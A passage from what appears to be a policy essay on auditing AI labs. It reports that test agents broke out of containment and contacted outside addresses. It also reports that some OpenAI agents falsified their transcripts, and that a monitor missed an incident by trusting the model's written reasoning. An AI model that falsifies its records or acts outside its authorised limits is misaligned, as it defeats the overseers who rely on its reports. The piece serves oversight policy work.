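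| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework |

Anthropic pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Evaluators who are there every day should learn more than visitors who stay for six days. An independent evaluator reading the agents' messages in May might have raised the alarm. But OpenAI staff saw some of the messages and still didn't stop the tests, so access alone may not be enough. Evaluators also need a way to report concerns to someone who can halt a test, or to the public if nobody does. Because the pledges are voluntary, a company can set narrow terms or end the arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable.

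The Illinois audits will be compulsory, which solves that problem. But developers will hire their own auditors, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment there, and a developer that dislikes one auditor's report may switch to a more lenient firm. Auditors will also judge each company against its own framework, so a company whose framework doesn't promise to contain models during tests could pass its audit and still have an accident like these. The audits may even encourage companies to make vague promises, because those are easier to keep.

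AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would create a state register that AI auditors must join and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register could help keep out the worst auditors, but the rest would still have an incentive to please their clients. The Gujarat reforms changed that incentive, and a state could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way.

Repeating a random sample of the checks would work less well here than it did in Gujarat, because break-ins are far rarer than excess pollution was there. Anthropic's first search found them in six of 141,006 runs. An auditor who read a random 1% of those runs, or about 1,410, would have a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Reading 20% would raise the chance to 74%, but the auditor would have to read more than 28,000 transcripts, and the runs that went wrong lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. An auditor would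 need to search for specific danger signs instead, such as contact with an outside address.

Auditors would also need software to read most of the transcripts, and it makes mistakes. METR had to rely on AI agents for much of its analysis of the Hugging Face attack, and it described them as often unreliable. Anthropic tested a new monitoring system on its own incidents and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it relied on the model's written reasoning and concluded that the target was simulated. Some of OpenAI's agents had also learned to falsify their records, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Auditors can check transcripts much more reliably if they also have network logs that the agents can't edit.

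Some politicians want to make disclosure compulsory instead of relying on audits alone. A letter about Meta's case from the Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and a duty to disclose incidents. Members of Congress can already ask companies for information, but they don't always get it. In September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not said how often its models had acted outside their authorised limits over the past year. A legal duty would apply to silence like Google's and make incident counts at American companies easier to compare. It would not reveal incidents that a company hasn't found, unless the law also required companies to look for them.
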